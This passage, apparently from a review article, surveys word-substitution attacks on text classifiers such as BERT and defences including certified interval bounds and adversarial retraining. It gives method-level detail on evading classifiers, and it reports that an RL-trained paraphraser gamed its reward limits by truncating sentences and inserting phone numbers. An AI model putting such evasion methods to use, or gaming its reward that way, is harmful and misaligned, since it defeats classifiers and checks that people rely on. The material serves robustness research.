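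Fluency is harder to judge consistently. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which did not involve adversarial texts, a language model matched the human consensus on sentiment for 99% of 100 texts, but on fluency for only 73%. The two human raters agreed with each other on fluency only 66% of the time (kappa 0.24). People can disagree about how natural a text is and still agree on whether it is readable at all. In *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), a study of rewritten factual claims, raters agreed perfectly on coherence, but less well on whether the meaning had survived (kappa 0.61). Those claims were generally easy to read, whereas *Steering Without Breaking* deliberately sampled texts across five levels of fluency.

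Agreement may be lower if an attack uses the judge as a limit, because the attack's search can find texts that the judge wrongly accepts, just as it does with a sentence encoder.

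## Can better word choices or better search win back the lost success?

Strict limits block most attacks, and some of the texts they reject are good paraphrases. An attacker can try to regain the lost success by searching more thoroughly or by finding better candidate replacement words. A more thorough search finds more of the adversarial texts in the allowed set, while new candidates change which texts are in that set. For example, if an attack takes its candidates from an embedding that doesn't list "movie" near "film", no search will try that swap.

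Better search alone recovered little of the lost success. When Morris and colleagues used a genetic search under the strict thresholds, the success rate rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. Other groups changed the candidate replacement words, which makes success rates harder to compare. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing published attacks directly because the attacks use different limits. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe an "improved" genetic attack that changed the search and also raised the candidates per word from 8 to 50.

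### Words that fit the gap

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses the sentence "The restaurant service was poor" to explain why this could help. Choosing a replacement by word embedding might give "broke", which matches the wrong sense of "poor". A masked language model is more likely to predict "terrible" because it uses the context "The restaurant service was".

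It may also suggest "excellent", which fits the gap just as well, so this kind of attack still needs a limit on how much the meaning can change. The three best-known attacks set very different limits.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Limit on meaning | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT's 50 best guesses for a hidden word | Sentence cosine of at least 0.8 | Same part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's 48 best guesses with the word left visible | Sentence cosine of at least 0.2; no listed antonyms in sentiment tasks | 40% of words |
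| CLARE | RoBERTa's guesses for a hidden word | Sentence cosine above 0.7 | Probability above 0.005 |

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) left the original word visible when BERT proposed replacements, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. This also saves time, since BERT can propose candidates for every position in one pass. The attack took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated words. The sentence-similarity limit will rarely exclude them, because the minimum cosine of 0.2, which Zhan and colleagues list among published settings, allows an angle of 78 degrees between the sentence vectors.

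Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, which can replace a word, insert a new one or merge two neighbouring words into one. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives two thresholds for CLARE, including a minimum probability of 0.005, which works as a language-model limit. The probabilities of all the words that could fill a gap add up to 1, so fewer than 200 can pass. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to one word, almost no others pass, whereas BAE always starts from 50 candidates.

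Each group compared its attack with TextFooler on Yelp reviews, using BERT as the target. The success rates for BAE and BERT-Attack are calculated from the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack.

| New attack | TextFooler's success | New attack's success |
|---|---|---|
| BAE, replacing words | 72% | 67% |
| BAE, replacing and inserting words | 72% | 87% |
| BERT-Attack | 93% | 95% |
| CLARE | 77% | 80% |

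The new attacks did slightly better or slightly worse than TextFooler, except when BAE could insert words as well as replace them. TextFooler's success rate varied by 21 points between the three papers, far more than it differed from BERT-Attack's or CLARE's.

### Fluent texts with changed meanings

Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three people to label texts from three datasets. The labels were correct for 84–85% of the texts in which BAE had only replaced words, 79–83% of TextFooler's texts, and 90–96% of the originals. On two of the datasets, BAE's texts scored about 3.9 out of 5 for naturalness, TextFooler's scored 3.2 and 3.4, and the originals scored about 4.3.

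These results conflict with those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose readers labelled only 55% of BAE's texts correctly, a far lower share than for TextFooler's. That study used an even stricter sentence limit for BAE, so the limit doesn't explain the difference. The later study's result is more convincing because it had many more readers and an independent team.

BAE's insertions also show that sentence similarity can be misleading. Texts with both replacements and insertions had higher similarity scores than texts with replacements alone, probably because inserting words let the attack change less of the original. Yet people found the texts with insertions less natural and labelled them correctly less often.

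To evaluate CLARE, Li, Zhang and colleagues showed people pairs of altered news articles, one from CLARE and one from TextFooler. People thought CLARE's version was closer in meaning to the original 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16% of the time, with no preference in the rest. They judged CLARE's version more fluent 43% of the time and TextFooler's 9% of the time. People identified the correct topic for 68% of CLARE's articles, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals.

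These judges had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers. That helps CLARE, because 64% of the words it replaced in news articles were nouns, and some of its swaps changed names. In one baseball report, it changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT". A news article can also keep its topic after losing many of its facts, whereas changing a single word can reverse the sentiment of a review. In a favourable restaurant review, CLARE changed a comment that a new server "did not impact our service" to "did not enhance our service". That may be why CLARE preserved the label much less often in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which used reviews.

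### The cost of a language-model limit

Li, Zhang and colleagues, unlike Morris and colleagues, tested how a language-model limit affects TextFooler. They left TextFooler's other limits in place and kept only the 20% of candidates with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity.

| | Success on Yelp | Perplexity on Yelp | Success on AG News | Perplexity on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | – | 51.5 | – | 62.8 |
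| TextFooler | 77.0% | 163.3 | 56.1% | 331.3 |
| TextFooler with the language-model limit | 34.0% | 90.0 | 23.1% | 144.6 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 83.5 | 79.1% | 86.0 |

The limit cut TextFooler's successes by more than half and the perplexity by nearly half or more. But added grammatical errors on Yelp barely changed, falling from 1.23 to 1.21 per text, which again suggests that perplexity is a poor measure of grammar.

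Some of the lost success may come from having fewer candidates, since keeping 20% of 50 leaves at most ten. Zhan and colleagues found that raising the number of candidates from 10 to 50 increased success on AG News by a relative 19%, averaged over several candidate sources. The language-model limit cut TextFooler's success on AG News by 59%, so the number of candidates probably explains only a small part of the loss.

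CLARE had lower perplexity than the restricted TextFooler and more than twice its success rate. This is good evidence that proposing words that fit the context works better than proposing neighbours and rejecting those that don't fit. The comparison is unequal, though, because CLARE can also insert and merge words. When it could only replace words, its success on AG News fell from 79.1% to 66.7%.

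Li, Zhang and colleagues also removed CLARE's limits one at a time on AG News. Without the sentence limit, success rose by only 3 points, to 82.4%. When they replaced the language model's likely words with 200 random ones, success rose to 95.7% and perplexity nearly doubled. The language-model limit therefore reduced success the most in CLARE, while the word-distance limit reduced it the most in Morris and colleagues' strict attack. CLARE has no limit on word distance, and its sentence threshold of 0.7 is loose.

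### The same search with different candidates

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the candidate words. It introduces two versions of A2T, one of the attacks in the detection tests described earlier. One version takes 20 candidates per word from a counter-fitted embedding, and the other takes 20 from BERT. Both use the same search, keep each replaced word's part of speech, require a sentence cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and change at most 10% of the words.

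| Success against BERT | Embedding candidates | Masked-model candidates |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% | 76.6% |
| MR | 20.9% | 37.7% |
| Yelp | 25.4% | 47.1% |
| SNLI | 53.3% | 77.9% |

The masked model's candidates raised success by 17 to 34 points. However, the embedding version also had to meet a minimum word cosine similarity of 0.8, so the limits were not quite equal.

Yoo and Qi found indirect evidence that some alterations changed a text's correct label, though they did not have people rate the texts. They trained new copies of BERT on the altered texts, paired with the original labels. If those labels were still correct, the training should barely reduce accuracy on ordinary texts. With embedding candidates, accuracy rose slightly on the three review datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. With masked-model candidates, it fell on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

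A second clue comes from RoBERTa, which was more accurate than BERT on every dataset. The embedding version succeeded less often against RoBERTa than against BERT, but the masked-model version succeeded more often. Yoo and Qi suspect that the masked model changed the meaning of many texts. RoBERTa would then classify those texts correctly more often than BERT, and the experiment would count its correct answers as errors.

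Another possible explanation is that the candidates came from BERT, whose guesses may be less effective against a classifier built on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect this, as do Li, Zhang and colleagues. If they are right, RoBERTa would look more vulnerable even if the substitutions had preserved every label. Human ratings could show which explanation is correct.

### Turning the limits into a reward

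Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, dropped word swaps altogether. They took a model that paraphrases whole sentences and trained it to produce paraphrases that fool a particular classifier. After each attempt, the model receives a reward,

r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V)),

where V is how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label has fallen. δ is 1 if the paraphrase satisfies every limit and 0 if it breaks any of them. There were five limits:

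- A second model must judge the probability that the paraphrase contradicts the original to be below 0.2.
- The two sentence vectors must have a cosine of at least 0.8.
- A third model must judge the text linguistically acceptable with a probability of at least 0.5.
- The lengths must differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase must not start or end with an added phrase such as "nonetheless".

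Suppose paraphrase A lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.5 and has a contradiction probability of 0.25, while paraphrase B lowers it by 0.2 and has a contradiction probability of 0.1. B's reward is 35 × 0.2 = 7, and A's is zero because it exceeds the contradiction limit of 0.2. If the reward were instead the fall in confidence minus any excess over the limit, A would get 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and B only 0.2. With such a penalty, an attack can exceed the limit and still score well if it fools the classifier badly enough. A hard cut-off prevents this, but it doesn't reward the model for getting closer to an acceptable text, so a contradiction probability of 0.21 is treated the same as 0.99.

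Roth and colleagues used both methods. The reward has a hard cut-off, and a separate penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original way of paraphrasing. The quantity that drives the training is

R = r − b − 0.4 × D,

where b is the average reward for earlier paraphrases of the same sentence. D is the average, per token, of how much the log-probability of the text has risen since the training began. If the trained model gives each token twice its original probability, D is ln 2, or 0.69, and the penalty is 0.28. With b = 4, paraphrase B has R = 7 − 4 − 0.28 = 2.72, and training makes it more likely. Paraphrase A has R = −4.28, and training makes it less likely.

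During training, the model still learned to get around the limits by cutting sentences to a few words, adding phone numbers and changing "fails to hit" to "fails to fail to hit". Roth and colleagues added the rules on length and linking phrases after seeing such changes.

In testing, the model wrote 48 paraphrases of each sentence, and an attack succeeded if at least one paraphrase fooled the classifier and met all five limits. The table compares the model with word-based attacks under the same limits, on MR and on a set of financial news sentences. The word-based attacks were at a small disadvantage because they also could not change very common words or change the same word twice.

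| Attack | Success on MR | Queries | Success on financial news | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE, replacing words | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| Strongest masked-model search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

The trained paraphraser beat the other attacks that used a similar number of queries, but not the most thorough word-based search. The count of 48 queries excludes training, which needed at least 2,972 queries per pass through the MR data, for up to 100 passes. A search would therefore be better for altering one review, though training might be worthwhile for altering a million. Results varied widely between training runs, and the table gives the best ones. The paper's text reports lower rates of 61.9% and 82.0% for the same method.

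Three of the researchers checked whether the sentiment had survived in altered versions of 41 financial sentences, without knowing which attack had produced each text. It survived in 59% of the trained paraphraser's texts and 50% of those from the strongest word-based search. The remaining 41% and 50% had the wrong label despite passing five limits, including one meant to catch contradictions. Before training, the paraphraser had preserved the label every time, but it rarely fooled the classifier. The nine-point difference between the attacks is weak evidence with so few sentences. The check also used a different way of generating paraphrases, which succeeded only about 80% of the time, so it doesn't show that the trained paraphraser beats the strongest search on both quality and success.

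### A genetic attack without similarity limits

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* introduces GAversary, a genetic search that uses context as well as an embedding to find candidate replacements. It hides a word, uses up to four words on each side to estimate a vector for the missing word, and takes the words with the nearest vectors. It then keeps the candidate that most increases the classifier's error.

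| Against BERT | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on MR | 57% | 29% | 77% |
| Words changed on MR | 13.7% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Queries on MR | 63 | 18 | 133 |
| Success on AG News | 14% | 13% | 23% |

The success rates are calculated from the reported accuracies. GAversary doesn't limit changes in meaning or part of speech, whereas BAE and A2T normally limit both. The paper doesn't give the thresholds it used for BAE and A2T. The comparison therefore can't show whether GAversary's results come from a better search, better candidate words or just fewer limits.

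GAversary was supposed to leave very common words alone, but it repeatedly changed "the" to "per", as in "cascade over per screen". In another review, it changed a "naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking to a "naturally whopping piece". No one rated the texts, and such errors barely lowered the sentence similarity score, which was 0.84 for GAversary's film reviews and 0.85 for BAE's.

Removing the limits did not guarantee success either. GAversary fooled BERT on 23% of news articles, while TextFooler had reached 87% in its original test with another trained copy of BERT.

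### Eight attacks under shared limits

Zhan and colleagues ran eight attacks on BERT, first with each attack's original limits and then with two shared sets. The strict set takes 20 candidates from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. It also requires a score of at least 0.95 on BERTScore, a measure of sentence similarity, and bars changes to very common words. The loose set takes 20 candidates from RoBERTa and has no other limits.

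| Attack | AG News: own limits | Strict | Loose | MR: own limits | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 18% | 10% | 82% | 61% | 30% | 97% |
| Genetic (Alzantot) | 26% | 15% | 37% | 52% | 33% | 75% |
| Faster genetic (Jia) | 16% | 21% | 42% | 43% | 52% | 93% |
| Improved genetic | 33% | 21% | 50% | 78% | 50% | 96% |
| TextBugger | 54% | 11% | 87% | 59% | 28% | 98% |
| TextFooler | 51% | 8% | 85% | 72% | 29% | 96% |
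| PSO | 57% | 26% | 94% | 90% | 47% | 100% |
| PWWS | 46% | 21% | 82% | 80% | 42% | 99% |

On average, the loose set raised success from 52% to 82%. It also seemed to improve the texts. Perplexity rose by 122% over the originals instead of 182%, and added grammatical errors fell from 0.69 to 0.21 per text. But the loose set doesn't require replacements to preserve meaning. Average sentence similarity fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, but this is weak evidence that the texts kept their meaning, because Chiang and Lee found that antonyms score about as high as synonyms on the same encoder.

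Under the strict set of limits, success averaged 28%, and perplexity rose by only 47%. The faster genetic attack was an exception. It succeeded more often under these limits than under its own, and its texts scored better on every quality measure. But it needed more than seven times as many queries per success, and its candidates had changed as well as its limits.

The columns for the shared limits give a better test of the search. PSO keeps many altered texts and steers each one towards the best versions found so far. Under the strict limits on MR, it succeeded 47% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 29%, yet their texts had almost the same perplexity, sentence similarity and share of words changed. Under the loose limits, PSO's texts were clearly better by these measures. Perplexity rose by 37% with PSO and 82% with TextFooler, probably because PSO changed 13% of the words and TextFooler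 21%. Under equal limits, a better search can raise both success and automatic quality scores. However, PSO needed many more queries, with 851 per success under the strict limits on MR compared with 121 for TextFooler.

Zhan and colleagues argue that the allowed set matters much more than the search, and TextFooler's results support this. Its success rate on AG News was 8% under the strict set and 85% under the loose one, while success rates within the strict set differed by at most 17 points between searches. The searches differed more within the loose set, but they may not all have had the same limits there. The three genetic attacks changed about 12% of the words in news articles and the others changed 16–43%, so the genetic attacks may have kept their original cap of 20%. Zhan and colleagues also gave the genetic attacks smaller populations and fewer rounds than their designers had used.

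The study also found that limits meant to protect text quality can reduce it. Adding a word-similarity limit consistently increased grammatical errors. Requiring the same part of speech lowered perplexity but also increased these errors. This is probably because the limits leave fewer good candidates at each position, so the attack has to change more words or use awkward ones.

Zhan and colleagues did not ask people to read any of the texts, so PSO's advantage may not extend to preserving meaning. They also attacked only BERT. In Sultana and colleagues' tests, the small edits that failed against much larger models were unguided, so those failures are little evidence of how well a thorough search for word swaps would work against such models.

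## Can a classifier be made robust to everything the limits allow?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, but a defender who knows exactly which texts the limits allow can try to prove that none of them changes the classifier's answer. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers and could prove this for about three-quarters of the test texts.

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test texts that it classifies correctly in every allowed version. Film reviews have too many allowed versions to check, so Jia and colleagues used an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy. The upper bound is the accuracy under attack. The lower bound is the certified accuracy, which is the share of texts for which they could prove that the classifier gets every allowed version right.

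### Interval bounds

The method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain that number for every allowed text.

Suppose a word's vector is a single number and the review is "brilliant film". "Brilliant" has the value 2.0, and its permitted replacements "clever" and "bright" have 1.2 and 0.9. "Film" has 0.1, and its only replacement, "movie", has −0.2. The classifier adds the values and calls the review positive if the total is above zero. The first word lies in the range [0.9, 2.0] and the second in [−0.2, 0.1], so the total lies in [0.7, 2.1]. The lower end is above zero, which proves that the classifier calls all six versions positive. A 100-word review with three options per word would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions, but the proof would need only 100 ranges.

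The ranges then pass through the network one layer at a time. If a unit computes ax + b and x lies between ℓ and u, the new range is centred at a(ℓ + u)/2 + b and extends |a|(u − ℓ)/2 to each side. For example, −2x + 3 turns [0.9, 2.0] into [−1.0, 1.2]. For a function that never decreases, applying it to the two ends gives the new range. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−1.0, 1.2] into [0, 1.2]. Jia and colleagues added rules for the multiplications in LSTMs and for attention, which lets a network weight some words more heavily than others.

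The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose x lies in [0.9, 2.0], one unit computes 2x, another computes x, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. The true score is x, which is always positive. But the method bounds each unit separately, with the first in [1.8, 4.0] and the second in [0.9, 2.0], so it gives the score a range of [−0.2, 3.1]. Because that range includes negative scores, the method cannot certify the review, even though no allowed version would change the answer. So although a certificate proves that the classifier is robust on a review, failing to get one doesn't show that an attack exists.

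Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, and the method puts a box around the vectors of all permitted words. The box also contains points that belong to no word. If two words have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), their box includes (1, 0). Jia and colleagues reduced this extra space by letting the network learn to transform the word vectors before the method draws the boxes. Without this step, no CNN they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

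### What robust training achieved

Ordinary classifiers get almost no certificates, so Jia and colleagues included the bounds in training. They minimised

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss,

with κ set to 0.8 for film reviews. They started with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them to full size. Starting at full size cost the CNN 5 points of certified accuracy.

The table compares this robust training with normal training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered versions of each training text. The attack is a genetic search.

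| Texts and classifier | Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Normal | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, CNN | Augmentation | – | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, CNN | Robust | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Normal | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Augmentation | – | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | Robust | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

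The two limits for the robust CNN are so close that only 8 of the 1,000 test reviews remain undecided. Computing all 1,000 certificates took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Augmentation did much better on SNLI than on IMDB, probably because four random versions cover a larger share of the possible versions of a nine-word sentence than of a long review.

The kinds of error also changed. The normally trained CNN switched from negative to positive when "found" became "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than". It had usually been confident about the original versions of the reviews it failed on, whereas the robust CNN mostly failed on reviews it had been unsure about from the start. The attack fooled the robust CNN with a couple of swaps or not at all, so making many small changes no longer worked.

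The robust CNN was 8 points less accurate than the normal CNN on ordinary reviews. It scored only 86% on its training reviews, less than the normal CNN scored on reviews it had never seen. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Some of the loss may also come from the set of allowed word swaps. In one of their examples, the attack changed a sequel "marred by the songs" to one "tempered by the songs". A classifier that must give the same answer for both has to ignore a real difference in meaning.

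Jia and colleagues applied the language-model limit only in testing because they did not want the classifier to specialise in the swaps that one language model permits. A proof that covers every neighbour still holds under any such limit, so a defender can change the language model without retraining. But the classifier must also resist swaps that the limit would have blocked, such as "large" in "my large brother", and this may lower its accuracy on ordinary texts. The 74.2% applies with the language-model limit, and could be lower but not higher without it.

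### Retraining on adversarial examples

A simpler defence is to run an attack on the training texts, add the successful examples with their correct labels and train again. This doesn't guarantee robustness, and researchers disagree about whether it helps.

Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the 25,000 in the IMDB training set. The classifier trained on this larger set got nearly all of the added examples right but resisted the attack on test reviews no better than the original classifier. It had apparently memorised the examples without learning anything general about synonyms.

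Lei and colleagues made adversarial examples from 20% of their training texts, and accuracy under attack rose for all six combinations of task and classifier. The smallest gain, for the CNN on news, was from 35.4% to 40.0%, and the largest, for the CNN on restaurant reviews, was from 23.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy on unaltered texts also rose for five of the six combinations.

Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on film-review sentences and adversarial examples made from them. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. Averaged over five training runs, neither set significantly changed BERT's robustness. TextFooler's examples also lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. This would be expected if more of TextFooler's examples had the wrong label.

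The amount of added data can't explain these results by itself. Alzantot and colleagues enlarged their training set by only 4%, which may have been too little, but Morris and colleagues enlarged theirs by 77% with TextFooler's examples and still saw no gain. Chance is another possible explanation, because Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied widely between training runs and even between stages of the same run. They suspect that TextFooler's developers, who had reported a gain from retraining, trained only one classifier on each training set and got lucky. Lei and colleagues also report only one figure per classifier, but chance is a weaker explanation for their results. If retraining had no effect and each figure were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise only one time in 64.

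The attacks differed too. Lei and colleagues paraphrased whole sentences as well as swapping words, so the classifiers may have learned more from their examples. But they don't say whether they attacked the retrained classifiers afresh or reused texts that had fooled the old ones, which would be an easier test.

The fluency of the adversarial examples used for retraining may also matter. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020), retraining on the genetic attack's examples did not protect a classifier from MHA, an attack designed to produce more fluent text, but retraining on MHA's examples made the genetic attack less successful.

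Studies also differ in when they make the adversarial examples. All three groups that disagree about retraining made theirs once, before retraining, so the examples targeted weaknesses of the old classifier. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, instead made new examples for each pass through the training data. They trained DistilBERT for one pass on ordinary texts and four on adversarial ones. On the same kind of film-review sentences that Morris and colleagues used, training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under TextFooler's attack from 5.5% to 17.7%.

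Even a clear gain in robustness may not extend to other attacks if it was measured with the same attack that generated the training examples. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on HotFlip's typos. It held up well under HotFlip but failed on most reviews when they checked every allowed text. The training had mainly made the classifier resistant to one search method, whereas a certificate covers any search within the limits.

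### Newer guarantees and larger models

Interval bounds work less well for networks that read a text word by word. Jia and colleagues certified 63.0% of reviews for an LSTM, compared with 74.2% for the CNN, and suspected that the bounds get looser with every step. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) explains when this happens. In one example, a simple network's memory is a pair of numbers, which it rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks to 85% of its length at each step. The bounds form an upright square, and a rotated square needs a larger upright square to contain it, so the bounds widen by 20% per step even though the memory is shrinking. After 20 words, the effect of a swap has shrunk to 4% of its original size, while the bounds have grown 38-fold.

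Mamba, a newer kind of network, avoids this problem because it multiplies each number in its memory separately, by a factor between 0 and 1, and never rotates them into each other. The ranges for those factors can still be too wide. Xie and Alanwar apply their bounds to the same kind of synonym swaps as Jia and colleagues, and they can also certify a document preceded by any number of altered copies of a passage. In one of their experiments, all of which used small models, models of a related type kept most of their certificates while classifying over 80% of ordinary texts correctly, but Mamba's accuracy on ordinary texts fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

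A different approach limits how steeply the output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a Growth Bound Matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the permitted range. If a swap changes the inputs by δ, then output i changes by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|, summed over j.

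If a score can change by at most 0.5 for each unit of change in a word's value, and a synonym is 1 unit away, swapping in the synonym moves the score by at most 0.5. The swap can't change a correct prediction if the correct label leads by more than the scores can move. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, so the network becomes less sensitive to every input. This method doesn't require a list of the attacker's synonyms, and for a bidirectional LSTM it was more than 11 times as fast as training with interval bounds.

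| CNN on IMDB | Originals | Genetic attack | PWWS | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 89.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 76.0% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 84.3% |

On these figures, the new method matches interval bounds under attack without losing accuracy on ordinary reviews. But the figures measure accuracy under particular attacks, so they are only upper limits on robust accuracy. Bouri and Saoud also claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bounds. The LSTM scored exactly 84.3% under the PSO attack, and the interval-bound classifier scored 67.6%, so the claimed figure appears to be an attack result and not a proof. Their formula for the LSTM covers only one step, and a certificate for a review would have to combine the bounds for every word.

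The same caution applies to their result for BERT. Their defended model had 90.6% accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews under TextFooler, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. This is a strong result against that attack, but they derive their bounds for LSTMs, CNNs and S4 (a relative of Mamba), not for the attention layers that make up most of BERT.

*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. Its bound on the output is the sum above plus a curvature term. But M already limits the slope everywhere, so that sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding a positive term can only loosen it. Penalising curvature may still improve training. The paper reports 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions, 23.4 points above the earlier method. The earlier CNN scored 67.3% there under PSO, so this too is probably accuracy under attack. The 90.7%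 is also far above the 73% that the earlier classifiers scored on unaltered questions, although robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy for the same classifier and texts.

*CluCERT* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to large language models. This method needs no access to the network's layers. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies them all and takes a vote. Suppose 95% of copies get the label "positive" and an allowed change could shift that share by at most 20 points. At least 75% would still be positive, so the vote could not change. Because the method estimates the share from a sample, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so the model by itself may still change its answer when "polite" replaces "thoughtful", as in one of *CluCERT*'s examples.

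### Attackers outside the allowed set

The main objection to all these guarantees is that a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the set of changes the defender chose. The proofs by Jia and colleagues cover only replacing words with listed neighbours, but a spammer may also insert sentences, delete words and misspell others.

Even if the attacker follows the rules, the certificate may not protect a deployed classifier. It covers texts reachable from the original, but the classifier receives only the altered text. The defender can certify the text that arrives, but some swaps work in only one direction, so the original may lie outside the certified set. Allowing a swap in both directions whenever either is permitted would fix this, but would give the defender a larger set to defend.

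A guarantee for one set of synonyms may not help much against another. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT defended with SAFER, an earlier method based on randomized smoothing, had 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler, slightly worse than BERT with no defence. TextFooler probably used words outside SAFER's set, though SAFER may also have certified few of the reviews. Interval bounds seem to transfer much better. In the table above, their accuracy was almost the same under three attacks that normally take synonyms from different sources. But Bouri and Saoud also describe a shared setting of eight neighbours per word. If all three attacks had to use it, they used only synonyms from the set on which the classifier was trained.

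Dyrmishi and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They trained DistilBERT on examples from either TextFooler or DeepWordBug, which introduces typos such as "pKorly" for "poorly", and then attacked it with word swaps.

| Texts | Training examples | Accuracy on originals | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | None | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| Film-review sentences | Typos | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
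| Film-review sentences | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | None | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| Offensive tweets | Typos | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| AG News | None | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| AG News | Typos | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on TextFooler's examples helped about as much against PWWS as against TextFooler, even though the two attacks choose their synonyms differently. Training on typos helped less in every case, and it still helped less with four times as many typo examples.

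To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the vectors that the classifier computes for the altered texts. Typos and word swaps moved the vectors in similar directions, which would explain why typos helped at all. But the texts with typos were bunched together, while TextFooler's spread more widely, into regions the typos never reached. The same study also tested the detection of traffic from hijacked computers, where training on altered records that could not occur in a real network gave 100% accuracy against an attack that produced only possible ones. For malware, where the two kinds of attack moved examples in different directions, such training gave little or no protection. Whether the training examples look realistic therefore seems to matter less than whether they expose the same weaknesses as the real attack.

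Dyrmishi and colleagues call TextFooler "realistic" because it is supposed to preserve meaning and grammar, but Morris and colleagues' audit found that it often fails to. Dyrmishi and colleagues demonstrated transfer only from one kind of word swap to another, and even then the best of these classifiers got fewer than half of the texts right under attack. They did not test transfer from word swaps to typos, which matters more for a spam filter whose attackers don't mind looking careless.
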